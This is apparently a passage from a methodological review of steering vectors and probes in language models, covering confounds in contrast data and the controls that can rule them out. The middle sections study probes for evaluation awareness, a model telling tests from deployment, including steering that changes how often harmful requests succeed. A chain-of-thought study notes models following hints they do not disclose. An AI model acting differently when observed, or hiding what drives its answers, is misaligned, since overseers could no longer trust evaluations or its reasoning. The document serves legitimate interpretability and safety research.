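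*RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on training logistic probes, has a more extreme overlap. One of its measures counts steering as successful when the probe's own probability for the altered activation reaches 0.9999. Adding *αw* raises the probe's score by *α* times the squared length of *w*, so a large enough *α* will reach the target even if *w* is a random vector. Near-perfect success on this measure shows that the researchers set the strength correctly. The paper acknowledges that such success doesn't guarantee good generated text, and adds a blinded evaluation in which another language model scores the outputs.

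A judge's scoring rubric can overlap with the contrast data too. *PERSONA* (2026) uses an automated procedure to generate the contrasting prompts, the test questions and the scoring rubric from a description of a personality trait. If a description of extraversion mentioned enthusiasm, the prompts might produce exclamation marks and the rubric might reward them. The vector would then score well for producing exclamation marks. The paper also reports scores on a separate personality benchmark, which is a better check because its questions don't come from the same generated material.

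### A control handle or a represented variable?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a steering experiment establishes only that the distribution of outputs changes with the strength *α*, which makes the vector what they call a control handle. Researchers usually want to conclude more, such as that the model "represents honesty" along that vector. This would mean that the vector corresponds to an internal variable through which the model computes its output for that concept.

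They describe several ways a vector could steer the model without being the proposed variable. It may mix several concepts, it may be one of many vectors that work, or it may exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't ordinarily use. They therefore ask for evidence that the vector works across different kinds of text and affects a limited part of the model. Ideally, the evidence would also show that the vector combines with the model's other computations as the proposed variable should.

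Venkatesh and Kurapath focus on whether the steering vector is unique. If moving along some vector *v*₀ leaves every output score unchanged, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ steer identically to first order, and measuring the output can't show which of them is the concept's direction. The confound problem is different because *v*₀ has no effect on the output, whereas the confound may cause the whole effect. A researcher could therefore know exactly which part of the vector changes the output and still not know what that part represents.

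They tested the argument for five traits, including formality and sentiment, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the mean difference changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider negligible. That comparison is informative only if the mean difference itself has a substantial effect, since two vectors that do almost nothing will also look equivalent. In one case, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar results, which is easiest to explain if neither moved the measurement much. Still, the claim that many directions barely affect the output fits Shafran and Geva's direct measurements of influence.

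Steering a feature can also change concepts other than the one it is named for. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and trained sparse autoencoders on two models' activations on these sentences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features. Most features correlated with only one concept, so they looked separate. The researchers then steered the best feature for each concept and used probes at the final layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. On average, the combined effect on the other concepts was larger than the effect on the target.

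That comparison is between the sum of several unintended effects and a single intended effect, so each unintended effect could be fairly small. The result is also about autoencoder features, not mean differences. But it held even when two of the labelled concepts had a correlation of only 0.1 in the training data, so an unbalanced dataset isn't the only reason a steering vector may have several effects.

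### What a change of topic can rule out

The control-handle argument is weaker for Marks and Tegmark's experiment than for most steering experiments, because they steered on a different topic from their contrast data. A confound specific to sentences about cities shouldn't have much effect on statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the template or the list of countries can't easily explain the large effects they found. Their contrast data also didn't include the words "TRUE" and "FALSE", so a simple preference for an answer word is a less likely explanation than in Yuan and Vlachos's experiment.

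Changing the topic doesn't rule out properties that accompany truth in both the cities and the Spanish statements. Text probability is one candidate, because its correlation with truth is 0.95 for the Spanish statements, even higher than for the cities. Marks and Tegmark also built a vector from the mean difference between nonfactual texts with likely and unlikely endings. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it closed 70% of the gap from false to true and 54% of the gap from true to false, compared with 77% and 90% for the cities vector. The vectors may differ in length, so these percentages don't measure how much of the cities vector's effect comes from probability, but they show that a vector built without any true or false statements can produce much of the same effect. There is also some evidence against probability as the explanation. True negated statements tend to be less probable than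 false ones, yet the cities vector steered slightly better after Marks and Tegmark added negated statements to its data.

All of their steering tests also measure the same choice between "TRUE" and "FALSE", which common belief could influence on every topic they used.

This ambiguity doesn't matter for some purposes. If a developer wants more polite replies to a known range of requests, and tests show that a vector produces them without unacceptable side effects, it makes little difference whether the vector represents politeness or formality. Joshi and colleagues accept that steering may need only a group of related concepts, not each one separately. They also discuss Nanda and colleagues' pragmatic view that interpretability methods should be judged by their results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is evidence about other situations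 only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere.

Whether a bare handle is enough therefore depends partly on how much the new situation differs from the tests. The politeness vector may work poorly when a user wants a reply that is polite but informal. A researcher who cites steering in support of a truth probe needs more than a handle, because the probe's scores have to measure truth. If the direction tracks common belief instead, steering may still work well on simple facts, but the probe may score a popular misconception as true.

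## What happens to the direction and its effect when the contrast data change?

Rewording the contrast data can rotate a mean-difference direction by about 70 degrees, while new examples in the same wording barely change it. The steering effect depends only loosely on the direction, and vectors that point in rather different directions can have similar effects. Two vectors with different names can also be so alike that a model gives the same answer word for word when steered with either.

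### One set of tasks in 36 framings

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). Researchers usually build such a probe from the mean difference between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that read like deployment. Many different texts could serve as either kind of prompt, and Noël measured how much the choice matters.

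The experiment used six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, each a short paragraph that accompanies a task. For example, one evaluation framing describes a supervised trial that an oversight team is watching live, and one deployment framing describes a private everyday chat that nobody records or grades. Each pairing of an evaluation framing with a deployment framing gives one direction, for a total of 36 per model. The tasks were byte-for-byte identical in every framing, so only the framings could make the directions differ.

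When Noël built two directions from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks, their cosine was 0.9995, an angle of under two degrees. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of 68 degrees. These figures cover ten models from four families and use activations averaged over the whole prompt, which includes the framing's own words. Using only the last token gave similar results, with cosines of 0.9835 for the same pair and 0.3520 for different pairs.

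The average cosine of 0.3749 overstates how similar directions with different framings are, because some of the pairs share a framing. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all 36, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. If the directions are about equally long, these shares give the expected cosines. Two directions with the same evaluation framing should have a cosine of about 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67, and two with no framing in common should have only 0.27, an angle of 74 degrees. Averaging over all combinations gives 0.375, which matches the measured value.

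### Why a held-out split is no independent check

The agreement of 0.9995 looks like strong confirmation, but the design almost guarantees it. Suppose the activation for task *i* under evaluation framing *e* is the sum of a part due to the task, a part due to the framing and a remainder that depends on both:

*h* = *T*_i + *F*_e + *r*_ie.

Subtracting the activation for the same task under deployment framing *d* removes *T*_i and leaves *F*_e − *F*_d plus the difference between two remainders. Adding tasks shrinks only the average of that remainder difference, so the direction approaches *F*_e − *F*_d, which still depends on the two particular paragraphs used as framings.

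In Noël's data, a direction built from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction built from all the tasks, so its task-specific part was only about an eighth as long as its framing part.

Holding out half of these tasks therefore still tests the probe on the same two paragraphs. Steering vectors from the two halves would differ by less than two degrees, so steering with the second vector would repeat the first experiment. The split can reveal whether a probe has memorised particular tasks, but not whether a different description of an evaluation would give the same direction.

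Some datasets are much more sensitive to individual items. Noël repeated the measurement on contrast data that Manek released with a 2026 study of evaluation awareness, in which the wording varies from item to item. A single item gave a cosine of only 0.138, while separate halves of the data still agreed at 0.931. Because the items vary so much, what remains after averaging can't be a quirk of one text. But a confound shared by all the items also remains, so even here the agreement between halves is little evidence of what the direction means.

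The choice of framing also changed whether evaluation-awareness scores rose or fell with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had reported that they rise, and Manek's results had the opposite sign. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated a fixed set of 400 test and deployment prompts. Over four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 when the supervised-trial framing was paired with a framing about an agent partway through a job, and −0.82 when it was paired with the private chat. Of the 36 pairs of framings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

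Noise in the prompts doesn't explain these differences, although a correlation over four models is fragile. When Noël split the 400 prompts in half and recalculated the trend for each pair of framings, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78. Noël estimates that comparing models with one pair of framings has a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited prompts would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54.

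Among the 400 prompts, the test prompts are multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe can score well on them by picking up the style of the text.

These results concern only probe directions and probe scores. Noël did not steer with any of the 36 directions, and we can't tell from a 70-degree change in a direction how much its steering effect would change.

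### Tests that look like tests

Researchers often train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and chat requests. Only the benchmark questions have answer options and fixed templates, so format is a confound. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format of the prompts.

To separate the two, Devbunova took user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had another model rewrite them as multiple-choice questions or maths problems. These prompts look like a benchmark but come from ordinary use. Devbunova also used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark, as prompts that look like ordinary chat but come from a benchmark. Devbunova then trained one logistic probe on only benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, and a second on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe,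 applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified a prompt as an evaluation.

| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings from a benchmark | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's predictions match the format almost perfectly. It classifies nearly all the reformatted chat requests as evaluations and misses every dialogue opening. Rewriting chat requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe seems to respond to templates rather than formal language. Length can't explain its training accuracy, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat requests.

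The second probe makes few mistakes on any of the four sets. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the activations contain information about context, which a probe can find once format no longer predicts the label. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe the result the same way in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the second probe's figures come from held-out prompts in the same four sets. All the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts do, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT requests would score just as well. The 100% figure for dialogue openings suggests this is happening, since the first line of a conversation gives a model little reason to think it is being tested. Also, neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests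 for safety testing, as an evaluation. A fairer test would use evaluation and deployment prompts from sources not used in training.

Nayan and colleagues ran Devbunova's four sets through a range of models and measured how well the models themselves could distinguish evaluation from deployment. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which Devbunova's second probe did well, scored 0.491, no better than guessing. If its activations contain a signal about context, the model doesn't use it to make this distinction.

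In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues trained probes on the original versions of the 400 prompts that Noël used and tested them on rewritten versions. The rewriting cut Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the internal signal doesn't depend on format. Noël's word-counting classifier suggests that the probes may instead be detecting style. A probe that detects style would also work on the rewritten prompts if the questions still differed from the requests in vocabulary and structure.

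Nayan and colleagues also steered with their evaluation direction, adding it at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The success rate of harmful requests rose or fell by 7.5 percentage points depending on the sign. Random vectors of matching size had no such effect, so something in the difference between evaluation and deployment prompts probably influences the model's behaviour. But random vectors contain neither the difference in context nor the difference in format, so this comparison can't show which one is responsible.

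### Changing truth judgments without true or false statements

In the biggest change to the contrast data in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark replaced true and false statements with 10,000 nonfactual texts. Each text ends in either LLaMA-13B's most likely next token or its 100th most likely.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference between the two groups had a large effect on verdicts about Spanish vocabulary, with normalized indirect effects of 0.70 from false to true and 0.54 from true to false. The logistic-regression direction from the same texts had effects of only 0.05 and 0.08. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were 0.68 and 0.27 for the mean difference and 0.18 and 0.46 for logistic regression, so logistic regression had the larger effect only from true to false.

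Probes from these texts were accurate on the Spanish vocabulary statements, where truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, such as those of negated statements. For example, LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", but that completion makes the statement false.

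Marks and Tegmark suggest that the correlation of 0.95 may also explain the steering effect, because they steered only on Spanish vocabulary. In their prompts, the example labelled "FALSE" says that "fruta" means "goat", and the example labelled "TRUE" says that "carne" means "meat", so the model could treat the labels as "improbable" and "probable". A push towards "probable" would then produce "TRUE". Steering on negated statements, with negated examples in the prompt, would test this, because the same push should then produce "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark list the strength of the effect as an open question.

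The paper calls the vector, which was built without any true statements, a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth vectors. This holds for most comparisons but not all. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it did better than the vector from "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, which had effects of 0.26 and 0.53. In the larger model, its effect from false to true exceeded that of three of the four truth vectors, but its effect from true to false was only 0.27, compared with at least 0.89 for the truth vectors. Steering the larger model only from false to true would therefore not have distinguished this vector from the truth vectors.

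### Adding statements that reverse the confound

Marks and Tegmark also changed the contrast data to cancel a suspected confound they call close association. In the plain city statements, the true ones always pair a city with its own country, such as "Beijing" with "China". In the negated statements, the false ones do. Pooling the two sets keeps the difference in truth and cancels the difference in association, as balanced templates did in the earlier example. The pooled mean difference steered better than the original in both models.

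Pooling "larger than" with "smaller than" statements weakened steering in the 13-billion-parameter model. In plots of that model's activations, true and false statements separate along opposite directions in the two sets, so most of the difference cancels when the sets are combined, which may explain the weaker steering. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separate along a common direction in both sets.

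A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this could matter. The two sets are equally large, so the pooled mean difference is the average of the two separate ones. If steering effects add, the effect of the pooled vector is also the average of the separate effects. In the smaller model, "larger than" alone had effects of 0.71 and 0.79. The pooled effects of 0.26 and 0.53 then imply that "smaller than" alone would have had

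2 × 0.26 − 0.71 = −0.19 from false to true, and

2 × 0.53 − 0.79 = 0.27 from true to false.

The same calculation for the larger model gives 0.65 and 1.05, about as much as "larger than".

Effects don't add exactly, especially near 1, so these numbers are only rough. They suggest that in the smaller model, a component that reverses between "larger" and "smaller" produced more than half of the original vector's effect from false to true, and about a third from true to false. That component can't be truth, because truth doesn't reverse between the two. The original vector had a large effect on an unrelated topic, but much of that effect may have had nothing to do with truth, which became clear only with the added statements.

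### When the failures all have the same answer

Steering results can depend on incidental features of the data. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered models on multiple-choice questions about dozens of behaviours. The effect varied widely from question to question, and for some behaviours many answers moved the wrong way. Part of the variation depended on spurious factors, such as which answer letter stood for the behaviour. Many vectors still worked when the prompt changed, but for several behaviours they worked poorly after even reasonable changes.

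New data can still contain such a factor, as with the vector described earlier that mostly made a small Llama model answer "contradiction". Yuan and Vlachos call the cause a label-outcome confound, because the model's successes and failures differed in the answer word as well as in reasoning quality.

Matching the type of problem in the two groups isn't enough to remove the difference in answer words. The paper's main text contrasts entailment problems with contradictions, but an appendix uses only contradiction problems. It compares 100 that the model answered correctly in a prompt with worked examples and 100 that it got wrong. The successes still end in the word "contradiction" and the failures in "entailment", which would also explain why the vector pushed towards "contradiction".

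A vector built from natural sentences instead of artificial templates also overrode the model's answers, even though the texts had different topics and wording. Yuan and Vlachos built this vector from the model's failures on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and applied it to MNLI problems that the model already handled with at least 95% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 35.4%. On the original problems, using the first principal component of the activations instead of the mean difference changed the result little, and accuracy on entailment fell to 44.2%.

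When Yuan and Vlachos assigned the success and failure labels at random, the resulting vector still changed every answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". They explain that the shuffled groups still differ in the answer word. But if the shuffling is random, the two groups should have the same average except for sampling noise. A likelier explanation is that this noise lies mostly along the directions in which the activations vary most, and one of those directions probably encodes the answer word. Yuan and Vlachos rescaled every vector to a fixed length before adding it, so even a tiny difference between the groups would produce a full-strength steering vector. If this explanation is right, the vector's sign depends on chance, and repeated shuffles should push towards "entailment" about half the time.

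### Two ethical theories with one steering effect

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, changed only the concept in the contrast data. The two concepts were Kantian deontology, in which an act is right or wrong according to the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which only the resulting welfare counts. For each theory, they compared activations on moral dilemmas under two instructions. A neutral instruction asked for a decision and brief reasons, and the other defined the theory and asked the model to apply it. They turned the differences into steering vectors using the mean, the first principal direction and the weights of a logistic classifier.

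They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on new dilemmas. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. For the Kantian vector *v*_K and the utilitarian vector *v*_U, Xu and Sun define

specificity for Kantianism = Kantian score with *v*_K − Kantian score with *v*_U.

They define specificity for utilitarianism in the same way and average the two. If both vectors only make the answers more philosophical, the subtraction cancels that shared effect. They set the smallest useful difference at 1/12, which is half a point on the scoring rubric.

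Prompting for one of the two theories raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1. The steering vectors, however, changed both scores similarly. In the main experiment, specificity was reliably below 1/12 in all three models for every construction and both positive strengths.

At the lower strength, between a fifth and more than half of the paired answers were identical word for word. In Qwen, most of these matched the unsteered answer. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all differed from the unsteered answer, so the two vectors had changed the answer in exactly the same way. This comparison doesn't depend on the scoring model, which matters because a second model's scores agreed only weakly with the first's on Kantian reasoning.

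The geometry explains the result. Any two vectors can be written as

*v*_K = *s* + *d* and *v*_U = *s* − *d*,

where *s* is their average and *d* is half their difference. For the two theories, *d* had only 5% to 8% of the squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between the vectors. The shared part *s* resembled the change in activations after a request to apply an unnamed ethical framework. It was less similar to the change after a nonmoral paragraph as long as the definitions. The contrast data had varied two things, whether the instruction asked for a theory and which theory it asked for, and the first dominated the mean difference.

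Contrasting the theories with each other removes the request, because *v*_K − *v*_U = 2*d*. At its natural length, a vector along *d* separated the theories about a tenth as much as prompting did, and so did a random direction. Longer vectors along *d* reached 25% to 40% of the separation from prompting before the quality of the answers fell too far, while a random direction of comparable length reached at most an eighth. A single vector at one layer, at least as Xu and Sun constructed it, apparently misses most of the prompt's effect on the separation.

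The same method worked better for optimistic and pessimistic tones, whose vectors share a smaller component than those of the two theories. At twice its natural length, each vector moved the answers towards its own tone in all three models, and the separation between the tones was 25% to 40% of what prompting produced. The test can therefore detect a specific effect when there is one. With the two theories, full and double length produced a useful difference in only one model, where both vectors moved the scores in the same direction by different amounts.

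On the dilemmas that Xu and Sun used to develop the experiment, three steering settings passed the usual checks. They raised the intended score, beat random vectors and preserved the quality of the answers, but their specificity was close to zero. A researcher who had tested only the Kantian vector would not have seen this and could reasonably have reported success.

### Similar effects from different directions

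In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) varied the contrast data more widely. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a tip from an unethical insider. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. To make the models mention the hints more often, the researchers built vectors from reasoning that acknowledged a hint and reasoning that didn't. They used four kinds of hint and three sets of questions.

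They also built the vectors in four ways. One used the model's own reasoning, and another used ready-made templates. The other two used gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model became likely to write a chosen text, which in one case mentioned no particular hint.

Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. On questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, vectors built in all four ways raised the share of answers that acknowledged the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. On the other two question sets, a vector built from the model's own reasoning raised that share by 10 and 6 points. The size of the effect depended mainly on the test questions and hint, and a vector built from a different hint or question set worked about as well as the matching one.

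This transfer rules out some confounds. If the vector for the professor hint had captured only professors or flattery, it shouldn't have made the model acknowledge a hint in a block of metadata. Nguyen and colleagues also checked on MMLU whether steering drew the model's attention to hints, making it follow them more often and so giving it more to acknowledge. The share of answers that matched the hint rose only from 32% to 35%, while acknowledgment rose from 62% to 89%. Among the answers that matched the hint, the share that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5%.

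The directions varied more than their effects did. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors for different hints had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. One vector transferred to other question sets even though its direction wasn't similar to those of their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets were moderately aligned, but steering had no effect on two of the three sets.

Two vectors can have equal effects even when their cosine is only moderate. Suppose two vectors of length 1 share a component *s* and are otherwise at right angles to each other. Their cosine is then |*s*|², and each has length |*s*| along the shared component. With a cosine of 0.49, that length is 0.7. If the model responds only to *s*, both vectors have the same effect, 70% of the effect of a length-1 vector along *s*. A shared component can't explain the vector with no alignment, which came from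 an early layer. The researchers chose the layer separately for each setting, and later layers can turn an early change and a quite different late change into the same result. A low cosine between vectors from different layers is therefore weak evidence about whether they work differently.

By the same calculation, each of Noël's 36 directions has about 52% of its length along the component they all share, since two directions with no framing in common have a cosine of about 0.27. If a model's behaviour depends only on that component, all 36 should steer about equally well at equal length, even though directions with no framing in common are more than 70 degrees apart. Their average should steer better, because averaging cancels much of the framing-specific part and leaves about 83% of the average's length along the shared component. If the effect comes from particular framings, some directions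 should steer much better than others. Equal effects would not establish what the shared component is, since all twelve framings could share a confound.

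## Which controls and removal tests tell the explanations apart?

Researchers most often compare the steering vector with random directions or with vectors built from shuffled labels. The steering vector should outperform both whether its effect comes from the named concept or from a confound in the contrast data, so neither control can distinguish these two explanations. The table shows what each control can rule out when the steering vector passes it.

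| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | Any push of this size has the same effect | Whether the concept or a confound causes the effect |
| Vectors from the same texts with shuffled labels | The texts and the method produce the effect without the labels | Whether the concept or a confound causes the effect |
| Random directions that disrupt unrelated text equally | The vector works only because it disturbs the model more | Concept or confound, and disruption of other kinds of text |
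| A vector for a rival concept | The effect is common to both concepts | Rivals that nobody tested |
| Contrast data with the suspected confound balanced or reversed | That confound causes the effect | Confounds that nobody suspected |
| An outcome that shares no answer words or format with the contrast data | The vector only favours certain words or a format | Confounds that affect both outcomes, such as common belief |

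### Random directions

If pushes along random directions change the behaviour as much as the steering vector does, the labels have contributed nothing.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran this control and two stricter ones on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours tested included refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Following a method called contrastive activation addition, Raj computed each steering vector as the mean difference in activations between questions followed by an answer that showed the behaviour and the same questions followed by one that did not. Raj chose the layer and steering strength on a separate set of questions, then kept them fixed and measured the gain on held-out questions. Each question had two answer options, and the gain is how far steering moved the probability of the one showing the behaviour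 in the intended direction.

Over 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, the learned direction produced an average held-out gain of 12.4 percentage points. For each combination, Raj also tested 20 random directions of the same length, 20 vectors built from shuffled labels, and 20 random directions scaled to disrupt answers to unrelated prompts as much as the learned direction did. All three kinds of control had average gains below 0.5 percentage points. Raj concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but warns that this doesn't make the direction a "unique mechanistic representation" of the behaviour.

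The near-zero averages for random directions are weaker evidence than they seem. Reversing the direction of a small push reverses its effect, and a random draw is equally likely to give either direction. The average will therefore be close to zero even if many of the individual directions steer strongly.

Raj also compared each steering vector with the 97.5th percentile of its controls. The vector exceeded that percentile in 96% of combinations when the controls were random directions of equal length, 84% when they were random directions with equal disruption, and 72% when they were vectors built from shuffled labels. A vector that falls short of the percentile has been matched by at least one of its 20 controls, so in 28% of combinations at least one shuffled-label vector steered as strongly as the real one.

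The number of random directions also limits what a comparison can show. A vector no better than random would still beat all of 20 random directions about one time in 21, and it would beat a single one half the time.

In some experiments, steering along random directions has almost no effect. In *The Confidence Manifold*, steering Qwen2-7B along the weights of a correctness probe changed the error rate by 9.1 points between the strongest push in one direction and the strongest in the other, compared with only 0.8 points for random directions.

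A random direction had a much larger effect when Jung, Kim and colleagues steered a model as it wrote stories, in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026). They first trained a probe on OLMo-3.1-32B to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters. They then had the model write 100 new stories in each condition, and pushed its activations along the probe direction throughout each story. Another language model identified and labelled the main events.

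Without steering, about 39% of the events in a story were social. At the second-highest strength, steering towards social events raised this share by 17.13 points, and steering away lowered it by 24.36. Steering along one random direction, of equal length and orthogonal to the probe direction, lowered it by 6.58 points (95% interval 1.92 to 11.16). At twice that strength, the same random direction lowered it by 7.81 points.

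If we compare Jung and colleagues' probe direction with the random direction instead of with no steering, the effect of steering away shrinks from 24.36 to 17.78 points, and the effect of steering towards grows to 23.70. This correction is right if any push of this size makes the model write fewer social events, but there is less reason to make it if this random direction happened to point away from social events. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control.

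Steering along the opposite of the random direction would help separate general disruption, which should lower the share again, from an effect specific to the direction, which should reverse. The published figures allow the same comparison for the probe direction. The average of its two effects, (17.13 − 24.36)/2 ≈ −3.6 points, estimates the part that doesn't depend on the sign of the push. Half their difference, about 20.7 points, estimates the part that reverses. Most of the effect therefore reverses, as expected if the vector carries information about social events or something correlated with them.

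### Equal disruption

A steering vector might beat random directions of the same length only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing directions at equal side effects.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) likewise adjusted every direction until it changed Qwen3-14B's predictions on neutral prompts by nearly the same amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence between 0.09 and 0.11. The steering vector, a mean difference intended to make the model less sycophantic, raised the score for how strongly the model preferred the non-sycophantic answer to the sycophantic one by 4.23.

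They compared the steering vector with 320 random directions. A first run used 100 directions per control, which was too few to meet their 1% significance threshold after correction for three controls, however large the vector's effect. None of the 320 had as large an effect as the steering vector, but they raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the vector's effect. If the score changed in proportion to the push, the effects of opposite directions would cancel and the average would be close to zero. Disturbing this model by that amount therefore apparently makes its answers somewhat less sycophantic whatever the direction. The opposite of the steering vector lowered the score by 3.90, so general disruption can't explain most of the vector's effect.

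A vector that steers better than random directions isn't necessarily the only one that does. Luo and colleagues grouped all the directions they tested by cosine with the steering vector. Directions with a cosine near 0.3, more than 70 degrees away, averaged 73% of the steering vector's effect, and those near 0.5 averaged 85%. The groups mix directions built in different ways, and the measurements come from one behaviour at one layer. But if directions that far apart have similar effects, the size of the effect can't show which of them the model uses for the concept.

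The match in disruption also holds only for the texts used to measure it. Raj chose steering strengths that kept three benchmarks within set limits. At the middle limit of 3 percentage points, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used to choose the strengths. The loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

### Shuffled labels

Researchers can randomly choose which text in each contrast pair counts as the positive one, then build a vector from the shuffled pairs in the usual way. If the real vector does much better than the shuffled one, the labels must have supplied something that the texts and the method alone did not. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, apply the same idea to probe directions by training a second probe on shuffled labels and steering with it at the same layer,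 with the same length and sign as the real one.

Shuffling can't expose a confound, because it breaks the link between the labels and the confound just as it breaks the link between the labels and the concept. In the earlier example with two templates, each pair differs by one unit of concept and one unit of template, so its difference is (1, 1). Reversing a pair changes this to (−1, −1). If *m* is the average of the signs after shuffling, the shuffled mean difference is

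*m* × (1, 1) = (*m*, *m*).

With 100 pairs, *m* is typically about 0.1 in size, so the shuffled vector has about a tenth of the real vector's length and effect. The real vector therefore has the larger effect in all three imaginary models, whether the model depends on truth, the template, or both.

Researchers usually rescale the shuffled vector to the original length before steering. In the example, this gives either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so the shuffled vector has the full effect with a random sign. Real pairs also differ in other ways, which reduces the overlap, but it is often still large. Of the 320 shuffled vectors that Luo and colleagues built, 25.3% had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one. Four, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, had a larger effect than the real vector. Because of these four, the real vector narrowly missed the significance threshold for this control.

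More pairs wouldn't reduce the overlap. Let *d*ᵢ be the difference for pair *i*, and let *u* be the unit vector along the real mean difference. After shuffling *n* pairs, the component along *u* has a typical size of rms(*d*ᵢ·*u*)/√*n*, where rms is the square root of the average square. The whole vector has a typical length of rms(|*d*ᵢ|)/√*n*. The typical cosine is the ratio of the two,

rms(*d*ᵢ·*u*) / rms(|*d*ᵢ|),

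in which √*n* cancels. The overlap therefore depends on how much of an individual pair's difference lies along the average difference. For Luo and colleagues' vector, the formula gives 0.61, and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. They recommend reporting these cosines with any shuffled control, since they follow from the stored activations without running the model again.

A similar overlap could explain why Raj's shuffled vectors had almost no effect on average but often included one that steered as well as the real vector. About half of the shuffled vectors that overlap with the real one point the opposite way, so their effects cancel in the average.

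A more informative shuffle would break the sets' link to truth and keep their link to the template. A researcher could assign true and false statements to the two sets at random, but write one set entirely with the first template and the other with the second. The mean difference would then be (0, 1), which has only a template component. Steering with it would have no effect in the model that depends on truth and the full effect in the model that depends on the template.

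### Testing the concept against a rival

A pure template vector is a simple case of a vector for a rival concept. Researchers build the rival vector by the same method as the original, steer with it at the same strength or level of disruption, and measure the same outcomes. This comparison matters because a vector can outperform random directions and still do no better than its rival, as happened with the interchangeable vectors for two ethical theories.

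Steering can distinguish two concepts only if they predict different effects on the behavior being measured. Yu, Kong and colleagues steered models' judgments of blame along probe directions for five properties, including whether a person intended an act and whether they could foresee its outcome. They expected strengthening any of the five to increase blame, so a direction for intention that mainly captured foresight could still have produced the expected result. To reduce this risk, they subtracted from each probe's weights the part that a combination of the other probes' weights could reproduce. This removes most of the overlap among the five properties, but not their overlap with other properties, such as how badly the story ends.

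Balancing or reversing the contrast data changes the vector itself, which separates the effect of the concept from that of the confound, as in the two-template example. Researchers can also keep the vector and reverse the suspected confound in the test prompts, as Luo and colleagues did for their vector against sycophancy. If a user states something false and steering makes the model more likely to give the right answer, the vector may favour facts, or it may favour contradicting the user. When the user is right, steering should make the right answer more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

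One study used two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a mistaken user and one with a correct user. It tested two models, each with two ways of scoring the answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which fits a tendency to contradict the user.

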